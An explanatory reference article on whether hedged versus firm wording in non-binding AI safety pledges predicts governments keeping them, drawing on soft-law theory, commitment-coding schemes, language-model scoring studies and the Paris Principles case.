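# Does Hedged Wording Predict Whether Governments Keep Their AI Safety Pledges?

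## What it means for a non-binding pledge to bind

Since the late 2010s, governments have made many promises about AI safety at international AI summits, in the G7 group of rich democracies, and in the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies. Hardly any of these promises are legally binding, so a government that breaks one can't usually be taken to court or made to pay damages. The wording of the promises ranges from firm statements of what a government will do to commitments only to try, or to act where it sees fit.

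Linos and Pegram's *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* gives a simple example of how hedged wording can matter. One state promises to destroy 1,000 tons of a dangerous chemical, and another promises to "make efforts to" destroy the same amount. If each destroys only 500 tons, the first has plainly fallen short, while the second can say that it tried, and nobody can easily prove otherwise.

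Firm wording may make governments more likely to keep a promise, as most people would guess, because failure is easy to spot. But firm promises could also have the better record even if wording has no effect. A government that already intends to do what it promises loses nothing by choosing firm wording, while a government with doubts has good reason to ask for softer wording.

### Soft law, and what "politically binding" means

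Soft law is lawyers' term for written international commitments that create no legal duty, such as declarations, principles and codes of conduct. The AI examples in Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* include the OECD AI Principles of 2019, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI.

The line between binding and non-binding agreements is less clear than it looks, and the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, is still working on it. Forteau (2025) points out in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* that one obligation is enough to make an agreement a treaty. In spring 2026, the Commission's drafting committee provisionally agreed a definition of non-binding agreements. According to Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*,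 it covers written agreements that do not "as such" create rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. A disclaimer of legal force in the text is "normally sufficient" to show that an agreement is non-binding. The committee did not say "always" because other clauses may contradict the disclaimer. It postponed to a later session the harder job of listing what to look for when a text has no disclaimer.

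Diplomats behave as if single words count. Bodansky (2016) recounts that the last issue negotiators settled in the 2015 Paris climate talks was a drafting error. The draft had "shall" where they had wanted "should", which turned a provision they had meant to be non-binding into a binding one.

States make promises that have no legal force partly because they are quick. Governments can agree and revise soft law without a round of ratifications, which suits a technology that changes every few months. Several governments told the Commission that the whole value of such agreements is their flexibility and informality, and *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) argues that states and firms often prefer soft law for good reasons. Soft law also lets governments sign something while they still disagree about the rules, and it sometimes becomes binding later. Pasqua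 traces parts of the European Union's AI Act back to voluntary ethics guidelines from 2019.

Non-binding pledges are weakest on enforcement. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* describes a database of 634 AI soft-law programmes from 2001 to 2019, by companies and non-profits as well as governments. Only about 30% publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. The count predates the AI summits, but it gives an idea of how often such mechanisms go unmentioned.

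A promise without legal force can still be politically binding, meaning that whoever breaks it loses reputation or goodwill. Other governments can complain, refuse the next favour, or stop doing their own part. *Paris climate deal needs to be politically, not legally, binding*, a Climate Home News commentary from before the Paris Agreement, uses the nuclear deal with Iran as its model. That deal had no legal force, but it set detailed limits on Iran's nuclear work and exchanged them step by step for relief from sanctions. The United States still withdrew in 2018, which shows that a government can decide to accept the political consequences of abandoning a pledge.

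### Obligation, precision and delegation

The usual vocabulary for comparing commitments comes from *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000). It proposes three scales, which allow finer distinctions than a single line between law and politics.

*Obligation* is the extent to which a rule legally binds those who accept it. An example of very high obligation is the article of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations that makes an embassy's archives inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be". The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation, has very low obligation because its signatories made clear that it was not a treaty.

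*Precision* is how exactly a rule specifies what to do. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour is more precise than "do not drive recklessly." Parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commit to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, but it is unclear what would count as a breach.

*Delegation* is how much authority a third party has to interpret the rule, apply it or settle disputes about it. The World Trade Organization has panels and an appellate tribunal for this. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but gives almost nobody such authority.

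An agreement can rate low on one scale and higher on another. The Helsinki accord scores at the bottom for obligation but fairly well for precision. Abbott and colleagues rate the G7 low on obligation, precision and delegation, and put it in the same row of their table as spheres of influence and the balance of power.

Obligation here means *legal* obligation, and soft law by definition carries little or none. By that measure, every AI declaration would score about the same. But "we will publish" commits a government more strongly than "we aim to publish", although neither is legally binding. For non-binding texts, obligation should therefore mean how strongly the words commit the speaker. It also has to be judged clause by clause, taking one promise, with one action or result, at a time, because a declaration can put a firm promise and an empty one in the same paragraph.

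A precise rule can be less strict than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour and take "drive slowly" to mean ten miles per hour less than usual. A "drive slowly" sign would slow them to 40, while a speed limit of 55 would not slow them at all. Likewise, a government can word a pledge precisely and still promise very little.

### Four ways to soften a promise

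A hedge is any wording that weakens a promise. Linos and Pegram group hedges as vagueness, options and caveats. It helps to count the soft verb separately, since it is the commonest device and the easiest to spot. Applied to the chemical, the four look like this:

| Hedge | The softened promise | The excuse after destroying 500 tons |
|---|---|---|
| Soft verb | "shall make efforts to destroy 1,000 tons" | We made efforts. |
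| Option | "may destroy 1,000 tons" | We chose to do less. |
| Condition | "shall destroy 1,000 tons, if national security allows" | Security did not allow it. |
| Vague content | "shall destroy substantial quantities" | 500 tons is substantial. |

Negotiators often combine several hedges in one commitment. The founding articles of the International Monetary Fund are a binding treaty, but they require members only to "seek to promote" economic stability, and then only "with due regard to" their circumstances. Hedging is therefore not limited to soft law, and a legally binding treaty can require very little. Declarations with no legal force can also be worded bluntly.

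Hedges also differ from formal exits such as reservations and withdrawal clauses, which a state must invoke openly and at a particular moment. Any signatory can use a hedge at any time without announcing it.

### Follow-through and effect

Suppose ten governments pledge to set up a public body that tests AI models. Nine already have one, and the tenth does nothing. A year later, a monitor finds that nine of the ten have what they promised and reports a score of 90%, even though the pledge changed nothing.

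Now suppose that ten governments pledge to do something that none of them does yet and none would have done without the pledge. If four keep it, the score is only 40%, but the pledge has changed what four governments do, which is far more than the pledge in the previous example achieved.

The monitor's percentage measures follow-through, meaning whether governments did what they promised. A pledge's effect is the part of that follow-through that would not have happened without the pledge. Anyone with time and access to public records can check follow-through, but measuring the effect requires estimating what governments would have done otherwise, which nobody observes directly.

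A government may also keep its pledge without solving the problem. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) notes that members of the international whaling convention stayed within their quotas, but the whale population crashed anyway because the quotas were too high.

### Does a good record mean anything?

The best-known debate over this concerns treaties, but it also applies to pledges. Chayes and Chayes assume that states generally intend to do what they have agreed to. They acknowledge that nobody can prove this, or the opposite view that states keep their word only when it suits them, but they argue that their assumption is plausible for three reasons. Constantly reweighing the pros and cons of a rule takes time and effort, so officials follow the one they have. States negotiate agreements to fit their interests, and negotiating can change what they take those interests to be. States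 also feel some duty to obey the law.

On this account, states mostly intend to comply, and when they fail it is often because the text was ambiguous, they lacked the means, or the changes take time. Lack of means is a serious problem wherever a government promises something that other people must carry out. A state that agrees to cut sulphur emissions has to pass laws, write regulations and then get power stations and drivers to change. A government that promises safer AI on behalf of private companies is in much the same position.

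Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the good compliance record but disputed what it meant. They gave the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to the music budget have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts the mistakes and finds about the same small number in both. This doesn't show that the extra rehearsals were a waste of money, because her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

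States also choose which agreements to make, so Downs and colleagues focus on an agreement's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A simple model shows why deep agreements should be rare where enforcement is weak. Two countries each start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. The deeper the cut, the more each gains by cheating, and that gain grows faster than the benefit of the deal. The only deterrent is that the other country will raise its own tariffs again for a while. With the numbers they chose, a 5% cut holds if the punishment lasts two periods, but even the threat of permanent punishment supports a cut of only about 37%.

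Their evidence from real treaties supports the same conclusion. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying gases came before countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol. They admit that later treaties are awkward for their argument because those treaties cut nuclear arsenals deeply with little enforcement. They answer that the Soviet system was collapsing at the time, so the cuts may not have departed much from what would have happened anyway. That may be right, but their account of what would have happened anyway is so flexible that it is hard to say what evidence would refute them.

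They also doubt that ambiguity explains most breaches. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s left words like "fortification" undefined, and Japan exploited that. But ship size is a number, and a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each still came out 20% over their announced size. Exact wording made the cheating measurable but did not stop it.

For soft law, the sceptics have the stronger case. Non-binding pledges lack the duty to obey that Chayes and Chayes rely on for treaties, and they also lack most of the punishments in the tariff model. We should therefore expect many pledges that ask for little and a misleadingly high rate of follow-through. But Chayes and Chayes's point about capacity still applies. A government may break an AI pledge only because a ministry had no budget, so it would be a mistake to count every failure as bad faith.

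### The selection problem

Governments choose the wording of a promise knowing roughly what they intend to do. Because of this selection problem, wording and behaviour can match without one causing the other.

Suppose governments keep 90% of 50 easy clauses and 30% of 50 hard ones, regardless of wording. If drafters use firm language for 40 of the easy clauses and 10 of the hard ones, and hedge the rest, governments will keep 78% of the firm clauses and 42% of the hedged ones. A researcher who looked only at the wording would wrongly conclude that it had a large effect.

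Linos and Pegram expect this pattern in most agreements, because negotiators use flexible language when a provision is controversial. Chayes and Chayes likewise write that when governments doubt they can comply with a strict rule, negotiations may end in a looser one.

The bias can also run the other way. Where governments distrust each other, they may use their most exact wording for the promises that are most tempting to break. The United States pushed for increasingly detailed arms-control treaties to leave less room for interpretation. The 1963 test ban is two or three pages long, while the later treaty on cutting strategic arms is the size of a telephone book. If 40 of the *hard* clauses and 10 of the easy ones were in firm language, the percentages above would swap. Firm wording would then look harmful even if it had a real benefit of ten or twenty points.

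Researchers can address this problem by comparing clauses that were about equally hard to carry out, or by studying a text whose drafters had little chance to fit the wording to the difficulty, but not by collecting more data of the same kind. Linos and Pegram found such a text, a set of UN principles for national human rights institutions.

Two questions remain for AI pledges. The first is whether independent readers can score the strength of a clause from its wording and arrive at the same number. Abbott and colleagues thought that ranking the precision of different formulations was difficult "except in a gross sense", though people have since built several scoring schemes. The second is whether, if readers can agree, the score predicts what governments and companies go on to do. A score might be useful for forecasting even if the wording has no effect on behavior, just as a nervous tone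 of voice can give away a doubtful promise. But advising negotiators to fight for "will" over "aim to" requires evidence that the word itself changes what happens.

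## How the wording of a pledge can be scored

A scorer must first find the promises in a declaration among the many sentences that only welcome, note or recall things. Researchers at the University of Toronto have done this the longest. They have checked G7 promises every year since 1996, and later added those of the G20 and the BRICS group of emerging economies. Their rules are in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (last revised May 2026).

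To count as a commitment, a passage must be discrete (one action or one goal), precise enough to measure, politically binding on the members, about the future, and about what the members themselves will do. "Peace" is too general, but "growth" passes because economists measure it by GDP. A pledge to import less energy by conserving it and by developing alternative sources counts as two commitments because it names two measures. "NATO should" counts as a G7 promise because G7 members largely decide what NATO does, but "Africa should" does not.

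Whether a passage is politically binding depends mostly on its verb, and the manual sorts verbs into three columns. "Commit", "pledge", "agree", "endorse", "seek" and "will" make a commitment, and at this stage "we seek" counts as much as "we promise". "Welcome" and "urge" do not make a commitment. Verbs in the middle column, including "encourage", "promote", "support" and "should", sometimes do. For example, leaders who "support the efforts of" an institution have made a commitment, but those who "support the principles of" it have not.

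### High and low verbs

Toronto's coders then sort each commitment as high or low binding. This binding level appears to predict compliance with G20 pledges, so it matters how clear the sorting is.

The manual contains three versions of the rule for rating verbs as high or low, and they don't fully agree. A list from 2020 puts "will", "commit" and "affirm" in the high group and "agree", "reaffirm" and "support" in the low one. A section added in March 2026 bases the rating on whether members promise to do more than before, so "promote", "adopt" and "build" are high, while "continue", "support" and "consider" are low. An appendix goes back to the three columns and treats the first as high and the middle one as low. That makes "agree" high and "promote" low, the opposite of their earlier ratings.

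The appendix then corrects the rating of "endorse" from high to low. It also adds "strive", which the G20 used in 2019, as a high-binding verb, because the *Concise Oxford Dictionary* defines it as to "try hard". That is difficult to defend, because a pledge to try hard does not commit a government to succeed.

The manual counts repeated promises as weak because "reaffirm" and "reiterate" commit nobody to anything new, and it treats the passive voice as another sign of low binding. For a commitment with two verbs, it lets coders go by the first verb, the strongest verb, the average or the context. Its worked table of G20 climate pledges mostly follows the first verb, so "we are committed to support" is rated high although "we support" is rated low. But when a 2018 pledge both reaffirmed and committed to something, the coders treated "reaffirm" as a preamble and rated the pledge high. Each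 of these decisions is reasonable, but another careful reader could have decided differently. The manual describes the two-way sorting as "efficient, fast and reliable", but its own lists give reason to doubt that it is reliable.

The 2026 test has another drawback for anyone studying the effect of wording. Coders can't always tell from a clause whether the pledge goes beyond current policy, because that depends on what the policy is. Juricevic's *Compliance with G8 Commitments*, an older student project at Toronto, also mixes wording with circumstances. It gave each promise up to five points for ambition: one each for changing the status quo, naming specific measures, setting a date, creating a new international institution and taking up a new subject. Only the measures and the date are plainly matters of wording. The other three points reward novelty, which is sensible in a measure of ambition,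 but because of the selection problem, how firmly a government spoke has to be scored separately from how much it had to do.

### Ranking the action

In the UN's Universal Periodic Review, governments examine one another's human rights records and make recommendations, which the government under review can accept or merely note. UPR Info's *Action category* (2016) ranks these recommendations by the action requested. In *Framing the Picture*, Edward McMahon, the political scientist who developed the scale, reports what share of almost 80,000 recommendations falls at each level.

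| Level | What the recommendation asks for | Typical verbs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seeking help or sharing information | seek, share | under 1% |
| 2 | Carrying on as before | continue, maintain | 16% |
| 3 | Thinking about a change | consider, explore | 8% |
| 4 | Action in general terms | promote, strengthen | 39% |
| 5 | A specific step | adopt, ratify, establish | 36% |

When a recommendation opens with two verbs, the second determines its level. "Continue and strengthen" is therefore level 4, whereas it would be low binding under Toronto's first-verb rule. A general aim with a specific example, such as improving women's rights by amending the family code, goes up to level 5.

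Governments' responses don't follow the order of the levels, which are supposed to reflect increasing effort. Governments accepted 88% of recommendations at levels 1, 2 and 4, but only 55% at levels 3 and 5. If level 3 recommendations were easier than level 4 ones, governments should have accepted them more often. A likely explanation is that "consider" often comes before something concrete and unwelcome, such as joining a treaty, while almost any government can say that it has strengthened something. A score based on the verb alone misses this difference. McMahon also accepts that a more specific recommendation is not always a better one.

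Researchers still use the scale. *The Universal Periodic Review* (2026) applies it to the recommendations that the United Kingdom received in its first three reviews. Scoring a pledge requires measuring both how specific it is and how firmly the government promises to fulfil it. The scale measures only specificity, because it scores requests written by other governments.

### Taking a clause apart

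Institutional Grammar, which political scientists use to compare laws and regulations, splits a rule into parts but doesn't score it. *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (Frantz and Siddiki, 2024) lists six parts: the actor, the modal verb (the "deontic"), the action (the "aim"), the object, the context and the penalty (the "or else"). In the invented rule "By June, each laboratory must send its test results to the regulator or pay a fine," the laboratory is the actor, "must" is the modal verb, sending is the aim, the results are the object, the June deadline is part of the context, and the fine is the "or else".

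A rule of this kind needs only an actor, an aim and a context, and coders may infer them from the surrounding text. This is fine for describing a law, but a pledge can be weakened by leaving out the actor, and a coder who inferred one would hide that weakness. The grammar also separates rules about what people must do from statements that set something up, such as "the board shall have ten members", whereas a word search for "shall" would find both.

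Rajamani, a lawyer who advised on the drafting of the Paris Agreement, offers the fullest list of what makes a provision bind. Rajamani (2016), in *The 2015 Paris Agreement*, looks at six elements:

- where the provision stands, since a preamble creates no duties by itself
- whom it addresses, from "each Party" to a passive sentence with no actor
- whether it sets any standard of behaviour
- whether its language is mandatory or only recommends something
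- how precise it is
- what oversight exists

In this scheme, "shall" normally creates an obligation and "will" implies a promise or expectation, while "should", "strive" and "encourage" only recommend. A single phrase can greatly weaken a strong verb. The Paris provision on planning for climate change applies to "each Party" and uses "shall", but it adds "as appropriate", which lets each country judge what that means. Rajamani sorts provisions into hard, soft and non-obligations, but says the boundaries between them are not sharp. Two readers could therefore agree on all six elements of a provision and still classify it differently.

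### The same word, different ratings

The table compares how the schemes treat seven common verbs. A dash means that the scheme gives no rating for the verb.

| Verb | Global Governance Program | UPR Info | Rajamani |
|---|---|---|---|
| support | Low alone, high after "will" or "are committed to" | – | – |
| should | Usually a commitment, but low binding | – | Recommends |
| endorse | A commitment, first high and then low | – | – |
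| strive | High | – | Recommends |
| encourage | Sometimes a commitment, and then low | Level 4 of 5 | Recommends |
| agree | Low in one list, high in another | – | – |
| promote | High in one list, low in another | Level 4 of 5 | – |

The schemes disagree partly because they have different purposes. UPR Info's coders rate "encourage" highly because a government that encourages something is at least doing something. Rajamani reads the same word as a treaty's advice to its members.

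"Should" is especially hard to score. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts a "should" as enforceable soft law if the body that issued it has enforcement powers, and as non-enforceable otherwise. By that rule, 55 recommendations were enforceable and 126 were not. The distinction is useful for a regulator's guidance, where a company may face consequences for ignoring a "should". Nobody at an AI summit has enforcement powers, so every "should" agreed there would count as non-enforceable.

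### A score from 0 to 6

The wording score is this reference's own device, built from parts of the published schemes. Nobody has tested it. It gives a clause one point for each of the following:

- Firm verb: the actor "will", "shall" or "commits to" do something. Verbs of trying, intending or recommending get no point, and neither does "may". In a chain such as "commit to strive", the weaker verb decides.
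- No condition: the clause contains no "where appropriate", "as resources allow" or similar escape.
- Definite act or result: an outsider could tell whether it happened. "Will support transparency" has a firm verb but fails here.
- Date: there is a deadline or a fixed frequency.
- Named actor: the clause makes clear who has to act. "We" and "each signatory" are enough, but "the international community" is not.
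- Built-in check: the text provides for someone to report on or review whether the signatories kept the promise.

The first three points correspond to the hedges that Linos and Pegram describe. The other points are for details that make a failure easier to notice. A pledge earns no points for being new or difficult, so that a researcher can measure difficulty separately.

Here is an invented promise about publishing test results, followed by four rewrites:

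| Wording | Points earned | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "By 31 March each year, each signatory will publish the full results of its safety tests, and the OECD will report which signatories have done so." | All six | 6 |
| "By 31 March each year, each signatory will publish the full results of its safety tests." | All except the check | 5 |
| "Each signatory will publish the full results of its safety tests where appropriate." | Firm verb, definite act, named actor | 3 |
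| "Each signatory will aim to publish the full results of its safety tests where appropriate." | Definite act, named actor | 2 |
| "Greater openness about safety tests should be encouraged where appropriate." | None | 0 |

Under Toronto's first-verb rule, the top four versions would all be high binding, because the first verb in each is "will". The last might not count as a commitment, because the manual advises caution with "should" in the passive. In that case, no monitor following the manual would check whether anyone had acted on it. Studies that use Toronto's data may therefore be missing some of the weakest wording, which a test of hedging needs to include.

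The equal weights are arbitrary, because there is no evidence that a date matters as much as a firm verb, or that either matters as much as a check. Other weights can change which clause ranks higher. "Each signatory will publish the full results of its safety tests" scores 4, and "By June, we will aim to improve openness where possible, and the OECD will review our progress" scores 3. If the check counted three times, the second clause would score 5 and the first would still score 4. Researchers could estimate the weights from pledges whose outcome they know, but with a few dozen AI clauses they would mostly be fitting noise.

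Adding the scores also lets good features make up for a fatal flaw. The first version in the table would still score 5 with "if it wishes" inserted, although it would no longer oblige anyone to publish anything.

Anyone who uses the score should report its six parts alongside the total. Two clauses that score 3 may have only a named actor in common. One could be a clear promise with an escape clause, and the other a vague hope with an annual review. If the total predicted behaviour, readers could also use the parts to check whether one of them, perhaps the date, accounted for most of its predictive power.

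### Would two readers give the same score?

A score is of little use if it depends on who is reading. The obvious test is to have two people score the same clauses separately and count how often they agree, but some of that agreement will be luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of halting AI agents, explains, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no better than chance and negative for worse than chance. The formula is

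kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two readers decide whether each of 100 clauses has a firm verb. Both say yes to 40 and both say no to another 40. They disagree on the remaining 20, and each reader says yes to ten of those. They therefore agree on 80% of the clauses. But each says yes to half of the clauses, so they would agree on 50% by chance, with both saying yes to 25% and both saying no to 25%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6.

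Now the two readers look for built-in checks, which are rarer. Of the 100 clauses, both readers find a check in 5, neither finds one in 85, and each finds one in 5 where the other does not. Agreement has risen to 90%. But each reader finds no check in 90 clauses, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is lower than before even though the readers agreed more often. *The Law of Stop* had the same problem with its own data, where kappa was between 0.32 and 0.47 for three coding decisions, and it recommends reading kappa together with the raw agreement rate.

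Few of the schemes come with figures of this kind. McMahon reports that an outside analysis found over 90% consistency in the coding of the human rights recommendations. If this means two codings of the same recommendation match 90% of the time, then kappa is about 0.85, given the share of recommendations at each level, which is very good. That would suggest that people can apply a verb scale consistently when it has short lists and clear tie-breaking rules, but it would not show that the levels are in the right order.

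Readers should calculate kappa for each of the six parts of the wording score and weighted kappa for the total. Unweighted kappa would treat scores of 5 and 6 as just as large a disagreement as scores of 0 and 6.

### Scoring by language model

Reading declarations clause by clause is slow for people, but language models can do it in minutes. Most published tests concern laws and regulations, which are similar enough to declarations to be informative.

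*Approaching the AI Act... with AI* (Galli, Dal Pont and colleagues, 2026) used Meta's Llama 3.3 model to extract obligations from the EU's AI Act. A keyword search found sentences with words such as "shall" and "must". The model then picked out the sentences that imposed a duty and split them into parts much like those in Institutional Grammar. Experts checked 60 sentences and judged 93% of the model's classifications to be right. The model correctly identified who had the duty over 99% of the time, and the conditions 97% of the time.

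These figures are less impressive than they look. The model classified 603 of the 729 sentences from the keyword search as obligations. If that count is right, a program that called every sentence an obligation would be correct about 83% of the time. The experts also agreed poorly on whether the model was correct, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that works for more than two readers) of only 0.29. Galli and colleagues conclude that the task is inherently subjective. For some of the parts, alpha was slightly below zero, which they take to mean that the experts were consistently applying different criteria. But alpha, like kappa, can be low even when experts rarely disagree. If they mark nearly every answer correct and their few objections fall on different sentences, alpha will be around zero.

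*EURO-5K* (Koniaris, Kotronis and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger dataset and has a more reliable human benchmark. It collected 5,253 sentences from 136 EU laws and trained models to find duties to report to an authority. The best models reached 0.89 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. Two human readers, working blind, had a kappa of 0.613. Much of the difficulty comes from sentences that resemble reporting duties but only describe the report. For example, "The annual report to be submitted by Member States" sounds like a duty to report, but the sentence goes on to state what the report must contain.

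Two other tests show where models tend to make errors. In *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), models correctly labelled each item they found as an obligation, permission or prohibition, but even the best model found only 84% of the items it should have. In *PolicyKG* (2026), a small model sorted the rules in institutional policies with 87% accuracy and a kappa of 0.71, but it read 22 of 75 permissions as obligations, often because of the word "may". This is among the most serious errors for a study of hedging, because it treats optional actions as firm commitments.

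Models can also give a strong word too much weight. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, added "must", "should" or similar words to everyday sentences that express no duty. The share that GPT-4o judged to express an obligation rose from 2% to 98%. On a scale from 0 to 5, people's ratings rose from 1.9 to 3.3, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.1 to 4.9. Giving the models worked examples with reasoning reduced the bias. A similar error appears in *ESGPT* (2026), where five models mistook a paragraph about phasing out coal for a company's climate commitment, although the paragraph summarized a UN report and the company had promised nothing.

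Several of these models are old or small, and current ones would probably do better. But a second model is still a poor substitute for a second human reader, because newer models may share tendencies that human readers lack. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), three recent Claude models sorted the instructions that programmers write for AI tools. Kappa was between 0.67 and 0.80 among the models, but only 0.46 to 0.52 between the models and human coders.

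Declarations are also harder to score than laws, because most duties in a law contain "shall", while AI declarations are full of phrases like "committed to working towards", which none of these studies tested. A sensible procedure would have a model split the text into clauses and propose the six points for each, quoting the words that justify each point. Two people would then score a sample without seeing the model's answers. Researchers could also change "will" to "aim to" in a few clauses and run the model again. Only the point for the firm verb should change. If the points for the date or the definite act also change, the clause's tone is affecting the model's scoring.

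## Firm and flexible wording in the UN principles for human rights institutions

Linos and Pegram used the Paris Principles of 1991, a UN text unrelated to the Paris climate agreement, to get around the selection problem. The Principles recommend how a country should design its national human rights institution, a public body that promotes human rights, advises on laws and often investigates complaints. About twenty countries had such a body in 1990, and almost 120 had one by 2017.

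### Three days in Paris

The Principles came out of a workshop that the UN called on 7–9 October 1991 to get existing institutions to cooperate. Few people expected a written standard, so many governments stayed away. Fifty people from 35 countries came, mostly from human rights institutions, NGOs and UN bodies. While they spent two days describing their work to one another, four of them, from the institutions of Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, wrote a draft. The meeting adopted it without debate on the last day. The UN General Assembly endorsed the text unchanged two years later, though observers suspect that many delegations did not know what they were endorsing.

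Which features the drafters worded firmly depended a good deal on who attended the meeting. The French ran it, and the Australians brought a draft based on their own institution. Both countries had commissions, which have several members and usually advise on policy and legislation. Hardly anyone came from Latin America's human rights ombudsmen, single officials who take up individual complaints. One participant recalled that "we didn't have Google" and that the group had never heard of Spain's ombudsman. Features typical of ombudsmen therefore ended up optional or missing because the drafters knew too little about them, not because governments objected.

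The drafters did have interests of their own. De Beco and Murray, in *A Commentary on the Paris Principles on National Human Rights Institutions*, quote a former Australian commissioner's view that none of the participants wanted their own institution to fail the new standard, which is why they drafted it "so widely and so flexibly". They may have softened the requirements their own institutions didn't meet. But the interests of some 25 existing institutions in 1991 are a poor guide to those of the governments that founded new ones years later.

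### Sorting the safeguards

Linos and Pegram listed 22 safeguards that help a human rights institution work. They classed eight as strongly recommended by the Principles and nine as weakly recommended. The wording for the eight is precise, with no options or conditions. The other five, such as protection from dismissal without good cause, were features of some older institutions but are not in the Principles.

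Firm items often use "shall", while flexible ones use "may". Under the UN General Assembly resolution that contains the Principles, *National institutions for the promotion and protection of human rights* (1993), an institution "shall" work to harmonise national law with human rights treaties, but "may be authorized to hear and consider complaints". Other flexible items are mandatory but vague. For example, members must have a fixed term, but the resolution sets no minimum length.

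A second international lawyer put 21 of the 22 safeguards in the same categories, a very high level of agreement (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93). Some of the choices are still open to argument. For example, one strongly recommended feature is "as broad a mandate as possible", which contains the hedge "as possible". The resolution also only "encourages" states to set up institutions with regard to the Principles, and it recognises each state's right to choose its own framework. This hedging applies even to the safeguards that use "shall", which makes it more surprising that the verbs mattered at all.

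### Were the firm items easier?

If the firm items had been the easy ones, the study would have the same flaw as an ordinary comparison. Linos and Pegram checked this in several ways:

| | Strongly recommended | Weakly recommended | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of older institutions with the feature | 63% | 64% | 48% |
| Controversy score at the Paris meeting | 0.63 | 0.67 | Not discussed |
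| Share of features in UN guidelines of 1978 | 75% | 56% | 80% |
| Difficulty, as rated by experts (5 = very difficult) | 2.54 | 2.53 | 2.22 |
| Importance, as rated by experts (5 = very important) | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

The strong and weak items were about equally common, controversial and difficult. The 36 experts rated the strong items as somewhat more important, which might have helped those items spread. But the experts gave their ratings about twenty years after the Principles appeared, and may have thought a feature important because the Principles recommended it.

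The strong and weak items also differ in subject, which the averages don't show. Most of the strong items concern the institution's legal basis or its advising, educating and cooperating. The weak ones include powers to compel evidence and enforce decisions, and limits on the government's influence over membership. A government that dislikes scrutiny might prefer the strong items regardless of their wording.

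### What governments did

The main test covers the 71 countries that founded an institution after the Paris meeting. Linos and Pegram compared the features each country adopted with those it left out, so a country that adopted many features overall could not distort the result. They also allowed for how common each feature had been before, how controversial it was in Paris, and whether it was in the 1978 guidelines.

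The odds that a country adopted a feature were about three times as high if the feature was strongly recommended as if it was omitted. The logit coefficient was 1.14 with a standard error of 0.18, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.2 to 4.5 for the odds ratio. Adding the experts' ratings of importance and difficulty lowered the coefficient only slightly, to 1.08. The coefficient for weak recommendations was −0.03, with a standard error of 0.17, so countries were about as likely to adopt features recommended with "may" as omitted ones, although the data cannot rule out a difference of several percentage points either way.

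In a version of the model that controls for countries' characteristics, the probability of adoption was 55% for an omitted feature and 74% for a strongly recommended one. Both figures describe institutions founded after 1991, so the difference between them is not a rise over time. The gap was much wider in authoritarian states (42% against 81%) than in democracies (60% against 73%).

Linos and Pegram also compared institutions founded before and after the meeting. The table gives the estimated probability that an institution had a feature of each type:

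| Countries | Type of feature | Founded before | Founded after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Strongly recommended | 65% | 78% |
| All | Weakly recommended | 65% | 58% |
| Democracies | Strongly recommended | 65% | 76% |
| Democracies | Weakly recommended | 65% | 64% |
| Authoritarian states | Strongly recommended | 65% | 81% |
| Authoritarian states | Weakly recommended | 64% | 44% |

The drop from 64% to 44% is the study's most troubling result. Linos and Pegram suggest that some authoritarian governments wanted credit for having an institution but feared a powerful one, so they provided what the Principles firmly required and less of the rest. If so, including a hedged clause alongside firm ones can be worse than leaving it out.

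The evidence for this is much thinner than the evidence that firm wording helped. Features that the Principles omitted also became rarer in authoritarian states, and weakly recommended features did not decline significantly more. Perhaps the hedged clauses had no effect and governments were building weaker institutions in general. The comparison is also between different countries, and the sample sizes imply that the earlier group included only nine authoritarian states.

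The main result also has a statistical weakness. It uses 1,539 pairs of a country and a feature, but the wording varies across only 22 features. If working with international organisations, one of the strongly recommended features, became fashionable in the 1990s for unrelated reasons, many countries would have adopted it at once. The standard errors would then be too small, because they allow only for similarities within a country. This is less of a concern because the pattern does not depend on one or two features: nearly every strongly recommended feature that had room to spread did so. For instance, the share of institutions with the power to advise on legislation rose from 63% to 79%, as Linos and Pegram report in Good Authority, a political science publication.

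### Chile's missing complaints office

The Principles seemed unlikely to have much influence in Chile, because most of Latin America already followed the ombudsman model. Conservatives had held up plans for a Chilean institution for years, fearing that it would draw attention back to the crimes of the Pinochet dictatorship. In 2009, Chile created a commission instead of an ombudsman. The commission had several features that the Principles strongly recommend but that were rare in the region, including seats for civil society and a mandate to bring Chilean law into line with human rights treaties.

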